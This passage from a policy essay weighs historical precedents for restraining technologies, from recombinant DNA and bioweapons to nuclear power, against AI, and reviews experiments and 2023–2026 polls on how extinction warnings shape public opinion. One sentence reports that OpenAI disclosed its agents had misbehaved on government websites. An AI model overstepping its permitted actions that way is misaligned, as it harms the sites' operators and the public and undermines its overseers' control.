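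Berg doubted that the same approach would settle later disputes. He thought it had worked because the scientists doing the research gave the warning themselves and agreed on a plan before opponents' positions had hardened. Newer disputes often involved economic self-interest. AI researchers have also warned about their own work, but by 2026 their employers had hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

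### Human cloning and edited babies

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, the only success from 277 attempts. Politicians, ethicists and many biologists warned against cloning people. Within a year 19 European countries had signed a treaty banning it, and many countries passed their own laws. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but offered no proof, and nobody else has shown that a human clone exists.

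People have refrained from cloning humans for almost 30 years, but they gave up little by doing so. Few people want a clone, infertile couples usually have other options, and most cloned animal embryos die before birth. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence that companies would give up a product worth trillions of dollars.

Germline editing is a better test, because many parents would pay to spare their children a disease. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made it practical in the 2010s. In 2015 Berg and Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, joined other scientists in publicly discouraging anyone from trying it in people. That December an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* set very similar conditions.

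He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway, and in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but none had made them public. A third child from an edited embryo was born in 2019. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

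The ban on heritable editing failed to protect three children, but it has so far prevented an industry from developing. Supporters of the inevitability argument can point out that one determined scientist broke the rule within three years, while opponents can reply that nobody is known to have followed him in the eight years since. A 2020 survey of national policies by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing and none that expressly permitted it.

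The restraint on embryo editing may not last. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Altman and his husband had backed Preventive, a start-up that studies embryo editing. In November 2026 a national dialogue in South Africa considered whether the country should allow it, according to a notice published with the Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility*.

### Biological weapons

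President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required the United States to do so. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had argued that they added little for a country with nuclear weapons, and that developing them would show poorer countries how to kill large numbers of people cheaply. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but it does not provide for inspections.

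The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and violated it from the start. In about 1973 it set up Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian drug organisation, which by later accounts employed some 30,000 people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation Meselson himself found plausible for years. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

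Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their sites in 1991 and found no weapons programme. Inspections might therefore have helped even if they had uncovered no violations, by showing Soviet officials that they were not in a race.

This is the most discouraging precedent for an AI treaty. It shows that a major power will sign an agreement and then secretly break it on a huge scale if nobody can check. It is weaker evidence about agreements with inspections. The American renunciation held, but Nixon had a more reliable substitute for the weapon he gave up, and neither the United States nor China has a substitute for advanced AI.

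### The atomic bomb

Physicists tried restraint before the race for the bomb began. Early in 1939, soon after the discovery that uranium atoms can split, Szilard asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing work on chain reactions. The plan failed because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published that spring. Within days of one of its papers, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about a possible new explosive.

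Szilard then pressed for an American bomb because he feared a German one. By 1942, Germany had abandoned any serious attempt to build a bomb during the war. Allied investigators found strong evidence of this in captured papers late in 1944, but the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, didn't slow down.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany had given up its own bomb program. Historians usually name him as the only scientist to quit the project for moral reasons. In a 1985 memoir, he recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. Rotblat also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in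 March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

The original reason for building the atomic bomb disappeared, but the budget, the staff and their curiosity remained, and people found other reasons to continue. An AI company that builds only because its rivals do could likewise find new reasons if those rivals stopped.

Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the work, and the first test took place less than seven months later. He had agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so he had little chance to start the spiral Glover described, in which each refusal encourages the next. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, by contrast, was public, and a senior colleague backed him. Rotblat's influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

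After the war, attempts at nuclear restraint had mixed results. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from this that rivals are unlikely to accept a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. That is a problem for any plan in which democracies secure their lead in AI before offering China terms.

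Most countries that considered building nuclear weapons did not end up with them. In a Verfassungsblog essay, Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 programmes that governments undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Many of the others gave up something of great military value, though often under pressure from a superpower or in return for its protection.

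These countries were not leading the race, but a slowdown in AI would depend on the leaders. The leading nuclear powers never gave up their weapons, but they accepted joint limits, which were closer to pacing than to a ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere in 1963, and the two superpowers restricted missile defences in 1972.

### Supersonic airliners and nuclear power

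Cost and public opposition can restrain a technology without a treaty. In 1971 Congress stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner after objections to its price, noise and possible effects on the atmosphere. Two years later, regulators banned civil supersonic flights over American land. Britain and France still built Concorde, which fits the inevitability argument, but only 14 entered airline service and the two governments never recovered the development costs. The United States lost little by staying out.

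Nuclear power was already a working industry when opposition grew. AI Impacts notes that until about 1970, each doubling of capacity cut the cost of new plants. Regulation and protest then made plants more expensive, so companies built fewer and learned less about building them cheaply. American safety oversight raised construction costs about tenfold. The effect varied by country, with France continuing to build reactors while Italy banned them.

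Limits on using nuclear power also slowed its development. AI Impacts is unsure whether limits on using AI would have the same effect, because a company might make dangerous progress without releasing much.

### How AI compares

| Technology | Commercial value | Military value | Capable parties | Visibility of cheating | Prior disaster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Large, but years away | Possible | Many laboratories | Low | None | Seven-month pause, then rules |
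| Human cloning and germline editing | Small so far | Little | Many laboratories and clinics | Low before a birth | None | No confirmed clones; three known edited children |
| Biological weapons | None | Limited for nuclear powers | Many states | Very low | Japanese attacks on China in the 1930s and 1940s | Treaty, with massive Soviet cheating |
| Atomic bomb, 1939 to 1945 | None at first | Enormous | Very few states | Low in wartime | None | Built and used |
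| Supersonic airliners | Doubtful | Little | A few countries | High | None before the US cancellation | US project cancelled; Concorde retired in 2003 |
| Nuclear power | Large, but widely spread | Indirect | Dozens of states | High | Worst accidents came after the slowdown began | Slowed in some countries |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Enormous | Large | A few companies, mostly in two countries | High for data centres, low for research | Break-ins, but no catastrophe | Undecided |

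People have held back some useful technologies, so the claim that useful technology is never stopped is wrong. But none of those technologies had AI's combination of commercial and military value, so the table gives no direct precedent for slowing AI development.

Maas, who is sympathetic to restraint, conceded in 2022 that AI lacks several features that had helped people hold back earlier technologies. Some abandoned technologies needed long development before they could yield a profitable product, or belonged to a single institution. AI companies sell each new model and use the income to build the next. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

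People who are more hopeful can point out that only a few companies are at the frontier of AI, while many laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and all of them still stopped. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better to AI if powerful systems need large facilities and easily tracked equipment, as they do now. It also warns that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a reactor is easy to recognise.

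The two sides also disagree about how much failure the world could tolerate. He Jiankui's experiment harmed at most a few people, and the Soviet weapons programme, though large, did not cause a pandemic. If one superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, as Scher and colleagues argue, a ban that worked only as well as these earlier bans would not be enough. This is a strong objection to relying on a weakly enforced permanent ban. It matters less for a delay of a year or two, which needs to hold only while researchers make AI safer and could do some good even if it held imperfectly.

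An analogy can also favour a particular policy. Someone who compares AI to nuclear weapons will think first of races and treaties. Coral, in *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, calls that comparison counter-productive and prefers to compare AI to a large public research project. The genome project may be a better model for spreading AI's benefits, but scientists did not fear that a completed genome would escape their control.

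Timing may matter more than any of these comparisons. Berg's moratorium came two years before Boyer founded Genentech, and governments banned human cloning before anyone had a business to defend. *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) asked whether AI leaders could copy those scientists when no AI leader wants to slow down unless everyone does. The AI leaders would also be starting much later, with investors to repay. Nuclear power is the only large, established industry among these cases that people restrained, and they did it mainly through laws and regulations that made building plants expensive or illegal, rather than by persuading companies to hold back.

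## Experiments and media studies on what warnings do to opinion

Laws that restrain an industry usually need public support, which warnings might help create. Survey experiments can separate the effect of warnings from that of other events in the same months, which is hard to do with polls.

Such experiments randomly assign people to read a warning or not. With enough participants, the two groups will therefore be alike on average in everything else, including their politics and what they saw in the news that week. Many researchers also preregister their experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they can't later pick whichever result looks best.

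### Do extinction warnings crowd out other concerns?

Like *Nature*'s editors, many critics think talk of doom draws attention away from present harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) test this idea, which they call the "distraction hypothesis", in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

Three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024 included 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of The New York Times so that what the groups read would differ only in content.

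Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. Not every experiment included every question.

| Judgement | Scale | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
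| AI can cause existential disasters | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI can cause existential disasters | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI can cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| AI can cause present harms | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 |
| Present harms are likely | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would matter a great deal | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Running many tests will produce some striking results by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Only three of these results remained statistically significant: the two increases of about a quarter of a point in AI's perceived capacity for existential disaster, and the February increase for present harms. If the warnings had distracted people from present harms, that last measure would have fallen.

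The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in the larger June sample. The June result implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely, though a small one remains possible. Even participants who had just read about extinction thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than extinction.

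Critics can still argue that the warnings distract newsrooms and legislatures, whatever their effect on the public. A survey participant can rate both dangers highly, but a newspaper has only one front page and a legislature has few days for hearings. Senators might, for example, spend a morning on superintelligence that they would otherwise have spent on biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure attention in newsrooms or legislatures, which would require finding out what editors and politicians dropped when they took up extinction.

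### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues, and then the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

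Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both polls. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most didn't change their estimate, but 29 raised it and six lowered it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

The people who knew least about the subject moved most:

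| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments. But only two experts changed their answers, so there may be nothing to explain. The pattern among the others is clearer and makes sense, because people who already know an argument learn less from hearing it again.

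There was no control group, and the audience was self-selected. People who have just listened to a speaker may also give the answer they think he wants, even anonymously. Another 40 people answered only the first poll, and if unpersuaded people were more likely to leave early, the average shift is too high. Soares also helped write up the effect of his own talk. The results are fair evidence that an evening of argument can change the views of interested newcomers, but they can't show how it would affect people who would never have attended.

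### Tone, topic and date

An Oxford dissertation included a control group, which the Harvard study lacked. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna describes randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI catastrophe, or none. One article was frightening, one stressed promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article most increased both people's assessment of existential risk and their support for a six-month pause. Of its readers, 9% chose the highest of seven risk levels, against 2% of the control group. But all three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the hopeful one did so at least as well as the others, apparently because readers found it more credible and came away thinking that regulation could work. Someone who wants a particular law may therefore do better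 to explain how it would help than to frighten people further. Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone may explain the differences.

Campaigners have compared messages about extinction with messages on other subjects. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children scored highest, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The team argues that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

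The ranking shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any message changed their minds or made them act. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the ranking of the whole mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that existential risk was not an effective theme for engaging the public. Less than a year later, Coxon's posts about extinction reached a huge audience. This shows that a warning about extinction can hold public attention in the right circumstances, though it doesn't refute the ranking.

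Experiments have measured how claims about AI and jobs change people's views on policy. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about what AI and automation would do to the economy. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

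The balanced statement increased demand for intervention, but people who read it or the optimistic statement were about three points less willing to sign a petition. Across the whole experiment, about 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did so on Change.org. Most of the other studies here measured only what people said, so their results may not predict political action.

Telling people that change will come soon seems to have even less effect. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when AI would transform work, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025). The dates ranged from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, but did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses or how much they supported government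 responses such as retraining. Amodei's warnings that powerful AI may be only a year or two away might therefore win less support for policy than he hopes, although the study tested forecasts about jobs, not catastrophe.

Zhang had earlier worked with Allan Dafoe on messages about a race with China. In their 2019 chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, they concluded that people who want to communicate the dangers of an arms race need to explain the policy trade-offs. They also warned that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tensions between the two countries.

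### Who gives the warning

Nobody seems to have published a randomised experiment on a warning from the head of an AI company. The closest evidence is a set of before-and-after surveys by a campaign group, Existential Risk Observatory. Its *Paper Summary* describes how Alexia Georgiadis showed 500 American and Dutch participants, 50 per survey, articles or videos about AI and extinction, including a video warning by Musk. Across all the surveys, participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

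The Observatory's follow-up in April 2023 tested seven more items on 350 Americans. An article in Time by Yudkowsky, who wanted to shut down AI development, raised the average estimate by 11 points. Another Time article, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, raised it by about four. These were the largest and one of the smallest changes, so trust in the outlet can't fully explain the differences, though the Observatory suggested that trusted outlets were more persuasive.

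These surveys had no control groups, and the items differed in length and argument as well as in who was speaking. Readers of the first study discussed why a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking did especially well. One credited Hawking's reputation. Another pointed out that an article mostly about Hawking had done no better than average, and that most of the clip was an interview with someone else. To test whether the speaker's name matters, researchers would have to give everyone the same words and vary only the name attached to them.

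Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, removed the names from real quotations before showing them to voters. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment, while 38% agreed with Altman that AI could make the future vastly better. Because Altman's statement was hopeful and voters didn't know it was his, the results don't show whether a warning is more persuasive when it comes from someone who builds AI. Altman's name might add authority, or it might make people suspect marketing.

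It is also unclear how telling people that experts agree AI is dangerous affects their opinions. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports that messages about scientific agreement increased support for AI research, mainly by making people perceive more agreement and feel more hopeful, but those messages were about beneficial AI. An honest message about extinction would have to mention that researchers disagree about how likely it is.

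### How extinction reached the news

Experiments show participants a warning directly, but most people see one only if the media or other people pass it on. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, studied this process using Twitter data from 2007 to 2018. They found that the image of AI as a risk was mostly associated with existential danger, an association that became popular after the last quarter of 2014. They attributed this association to public statements by experts rather than to any actual disaster.

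Musk's "demon" remark and Hawking's BBC interview both came in that quarter, so the timing fits. But it doesn't prove that they changed public opinion, because Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had appeared a few months earlier and Twitter users were not typical of the public. No AI system had yet done anything that looked like escaping control, so there were also few events to influence opinion besides experts' statements.

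Press coverage of AI has grown more negative. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2017 analysis of three decades of New York Times articles that found more optimism than pessimism about AI. It also describes a study by Sanguinetti and Palomo, which compared newspaper headlines from before and after the launch of ChatGPT and found more coverage and more negative sentiment after the launch. Journalists also had the product itself to write about, so the comparison can't show how much of the change was due to warnings.

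More coverage doesn't always lead people to search for information. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when news stories linked suicides to chatbots. Searches are a poor measure of opinion, since someone who has read a front-page story may have no reason to look it up. Still, the contrast suggests that a story with a recognisable victim can interest people in regulation when a statement by eminent scientists does not.

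### How large the effects are, and whether they last

Reading a warning once usually changes opinion modestly. The change was a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in Hoes and Gilardi's study, and about seven percentage points for the pessimistic statement in Battiston and colleagues' study. Before-and-after studies found that the estimated chance of disaster rose by six or seven points on average, but some of that increase may come from asking people the same question twice.

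Little is known about how long the changes last, because these researchers mostly questioned people straight after they had read or heard something. Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but it did not follow up with its own participants.

Outside a survey, people can ignore a warning, and those who notice it may hear a rebuttal the same day. This would make the effects of real warnings smaller than those measured in experiments. But a real warning may reach someone repeatedly for weeks and through people they trust, while participants in an experiment read a few paragraphs by a stranger. Most of the experiments also took place before the events of 2026. If the Harvard pattern holds more widely, each new warning will change fewer people's minds as the argument becomes familiar.

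Even a real effect could be hard to see in national polls. If a third of a country's adults read a warning as persuasive as the pessimistic statement about jobs and reacted as the participants did, national support for government action would rise by about two points. That is less than the usual margin of error in a poll of 1,000 people.

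## Polls before and after the warnings

On 3 April 2023, 12 days after the date on the pause letter, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023). The results are a useful baseline for American opinion: 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. YouGov asked again that November. MarketingProfs, a marketing website, reported the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) published two more.

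| Date | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points in 20 months, even though the heads of three frontier companies signed the extinction statement early in that period. The first survey came after the pause letter, so this series can't show whether the letter raised concern. If it did, the effect had faded by the end of 2024. The later rise is less certain. Each 2025 poll probably had a margin of error of about four points, so the margin on the difference between them is nearly six points, the same size as the rise.

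In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more Americans than AI did. In a separate survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. Some of the concern about AI may therefore be a more general unease about technology.

### "Could", "concerned" and "likely"

Polls that worded the question differently in 2023 got very different results. In May, 61% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) found that in July three in four Democrats, and the same share of Republicans, thought AI could eventually threaten the human race's existence. But in April, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults how likely AI was to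 cause extinction. Only 9% thought it at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within 50.

Opinion can't have swung that far in four months. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 can truthfully say that AI could end humanity, and may well be concerned about it, but wouldn't call it likely. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, also pointed out that the "how concerned" question is ambiguous, because it is unclear whether people should take into account how likely they think extinction is.

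Polls that ask whether AI is "likely" to end humanity also give inconsistent results. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told Yahoo and YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity. About seven months later, the online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters, and only 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Belief in extinction probably didn't halve in that time, because other measures of opinion about AI were getting worse. Some people may think AI could "destroy humanity" by ruining human life without killing everyone, and registered voters differ somewhat from adults in general.

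### The polls of September 2026

Pollsters published at least five national surveys in the month after Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Politico's began the day after Amodei's essay appeared, and its main results are in Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the following weekend. Quinnipiac University and AP-NORC polled at the end of the month and published their results in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), respectively. The table compares these surveys' questions with those The Argument asked before the summer's break-ins. Quotation marks show the pollsters' or reporters' own words.

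| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May to 3 June | The Argument, via Jain | 3,008 registered voters | Is it "likely humanity would go extinct because of AI"? | 27% likely |
| 13 to 15 September | Politico, via Anadolu Agency | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
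| 13 to 15 September | Politico, via Anadolu Agency | 2,064 adults | Is AI "good enough", so that development should pause, or should it continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| 17 to 20 September | Reuters/Ipsos, via Lange | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| 24 to 27 September | Quinnipiac University | 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival"? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
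| 24 to 27 September | Quinnipiac University | 1,202 adults | Which of four options comes closest to what US AI companies should do? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| 24 to 28 September | AP-NORC | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |

The share of Americans who feared for humanity that month depended on the question. 37% saw a "significant" risk or worse, 63% saw at least a moderate one, and 73% were concerned about a potential threat.

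*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) overstates the results of Politico's poll. People who call a risk moderate aren't necessarily terrified, and 22% thought the risk was very small or non-existent. The word "now" also implies that opinion has changed, which a question asked once can't show.

The "almost certain" answers from 17% of respondents are hard to take literally, since the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5%. Some of these respondents probably chose the strongest answer to show how worried or angry they were.

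The public also worries more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The two findings are compatible, because someone can have both fears and think one is worse.

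### Did the warnings change opinion?

Only questions that a pollster asked in the same words before and after 8 September can show a change. Reuters/Ipsos repeated a question on AI's effect on society. Quinnipiac repeated one on AI in daily life and one on data centres. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) gives the March result for the daily-life question, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) covers the data-centre question.

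| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% (17 to 20 September) |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 55% (March) | 53% (24 to 27 September) |
| Would oppose a new data centre in the community | 65% (March) | 72% (24 to 27 September) |

The first rise may be due to chance. Lange gives the September poll a margin of error of three points. If August's was similar, the difference between the two has a margin of about four points. The small fall in the second row may also be due to chance. Opposition to data centres probably did grow, but higher electricity prices explain that better than fear of extinction does.

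These questions measure people's general mood about AI. A person could become much more afraid of extinction in September without changing their mind about AI in daily life. Still, 69% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If the warnings had transformed opinion about AI in general, it should have shifted by more than three points by then.

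Most of the decline in opinion of AI came earlier. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a similar rise, from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, on a question that also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. That rise brought the share almost back to its 2023 level of 40%. It was steepest among adults under 30, reaching 47%.

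Worry about jobs is a likely cause. In Gallup's surveys, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years rose from 73% to 79%. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 30% of employed people were concerned in March that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. By June, after a series of job cuts that Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) linked to AI, about half of Americans feared that it could put someone in their household out of work. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also found rising worry about job losses that month.

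Most Americans already wanted AI to slow down when Amodei and Altman called for slower development. In July 2023, 72% preferred slowing its development and 8% preferred speeding it up. In May 2026, 71% told The Economist and YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's 64% in September is lower, but the pollsters and their questions differ, so it doesn't show that concern fell. The earlier polls make it hard to credit Amodei and Altman with creating the majority.

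Even a clear rise in September would be hard to attribute to the warnings. The July break-ins were still in the news, candidates were campaigning for the midterm elections of 3 November, and residents in many places were fighting data centres. On 25 September, while Quinnipiac and AP-NORC were interviewing people, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had misbehaved on government websites and paused its training. Separating these causes would have required polling the same people every few days, starting before Coxon resigned.

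### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Claims Journal reported that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development, but most of them wanted only to slow it. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's option of stopping until safety can be evaluated is a pause rather than a permanent stop.

Support for a pause depends heavily on the other options a poll offers. It was 30% when Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, but 48% when Politico offered only a pause or continued development. If the two samples held the same views, about two in five of the people who preferred slowing down would choose a pause when slowing down wasn't offered, so campaigners who cite the 48% are counting many people whose first choice is to slow down.

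Slowing AI development also looks less popular when people choose among several remedies. Late in 2025, Anthropic asked Americans to pick up to three measures that would best ensure AI benefits humanity. Slowing development for safety was chosen by 27%, while 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm. Some respondents may want AI to slow down but think legal liability would do more good.

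Most Americans prioritize safety over competing with China if they have to choose. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but the pollster didn't ask them to weigh that against safety. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more, and 23% said staying ahead of the rest of the world did. The survey didn't tell people how far ahead China might get, which made this an easy choice.

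Party differences were moderate. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58% wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. More Trump voters wanted a pause than wanted development to continue (40%), even though the president opposed slowing down.

### Trust in AI companies

The AI company Anthropic (2026) commissioned the largest survey on this subject, for which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. State and local government got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%. Anthropic had little reason to invent such an unflattering result, although the result does support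 the case for mandatory outside testing that the company makes alongside the findings.

Other pollsters found similar distrust with different questions. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 24% had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. Gallup asked about businesses in general and found that 27% trusted them to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. These figures can't show whether the warnings changed trust, because nobody asked the same question shortly before and after them.

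People can distrust AI leaders and still take their warnings as sincere. About half of those in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. Someone who thinks a chief executive expects AI to endanger everyone, and sees him building it anyway, has a good reason not to trust him.

The same distrust may explain why so many people want outside control. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require companies to meet independent standards even if this slowed development.

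### Outside the United States

Americans worry about AI more than people in most countries do. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in the spring of 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea and a median of 34% across all the countries. American majorities for slowing AI are therefore a poor guide to opinion elsewhere, which matters for any international agreement.

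In Britain, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask people to describe in their own words what worried them about AI. Misuse, such as fraud, deepfakes and abuse, came up in 32% of the interviews, and ethics and fairness in 26%. Open questions like this show what people are thinking about before a pollster mentions extinction.

### Belief without priority

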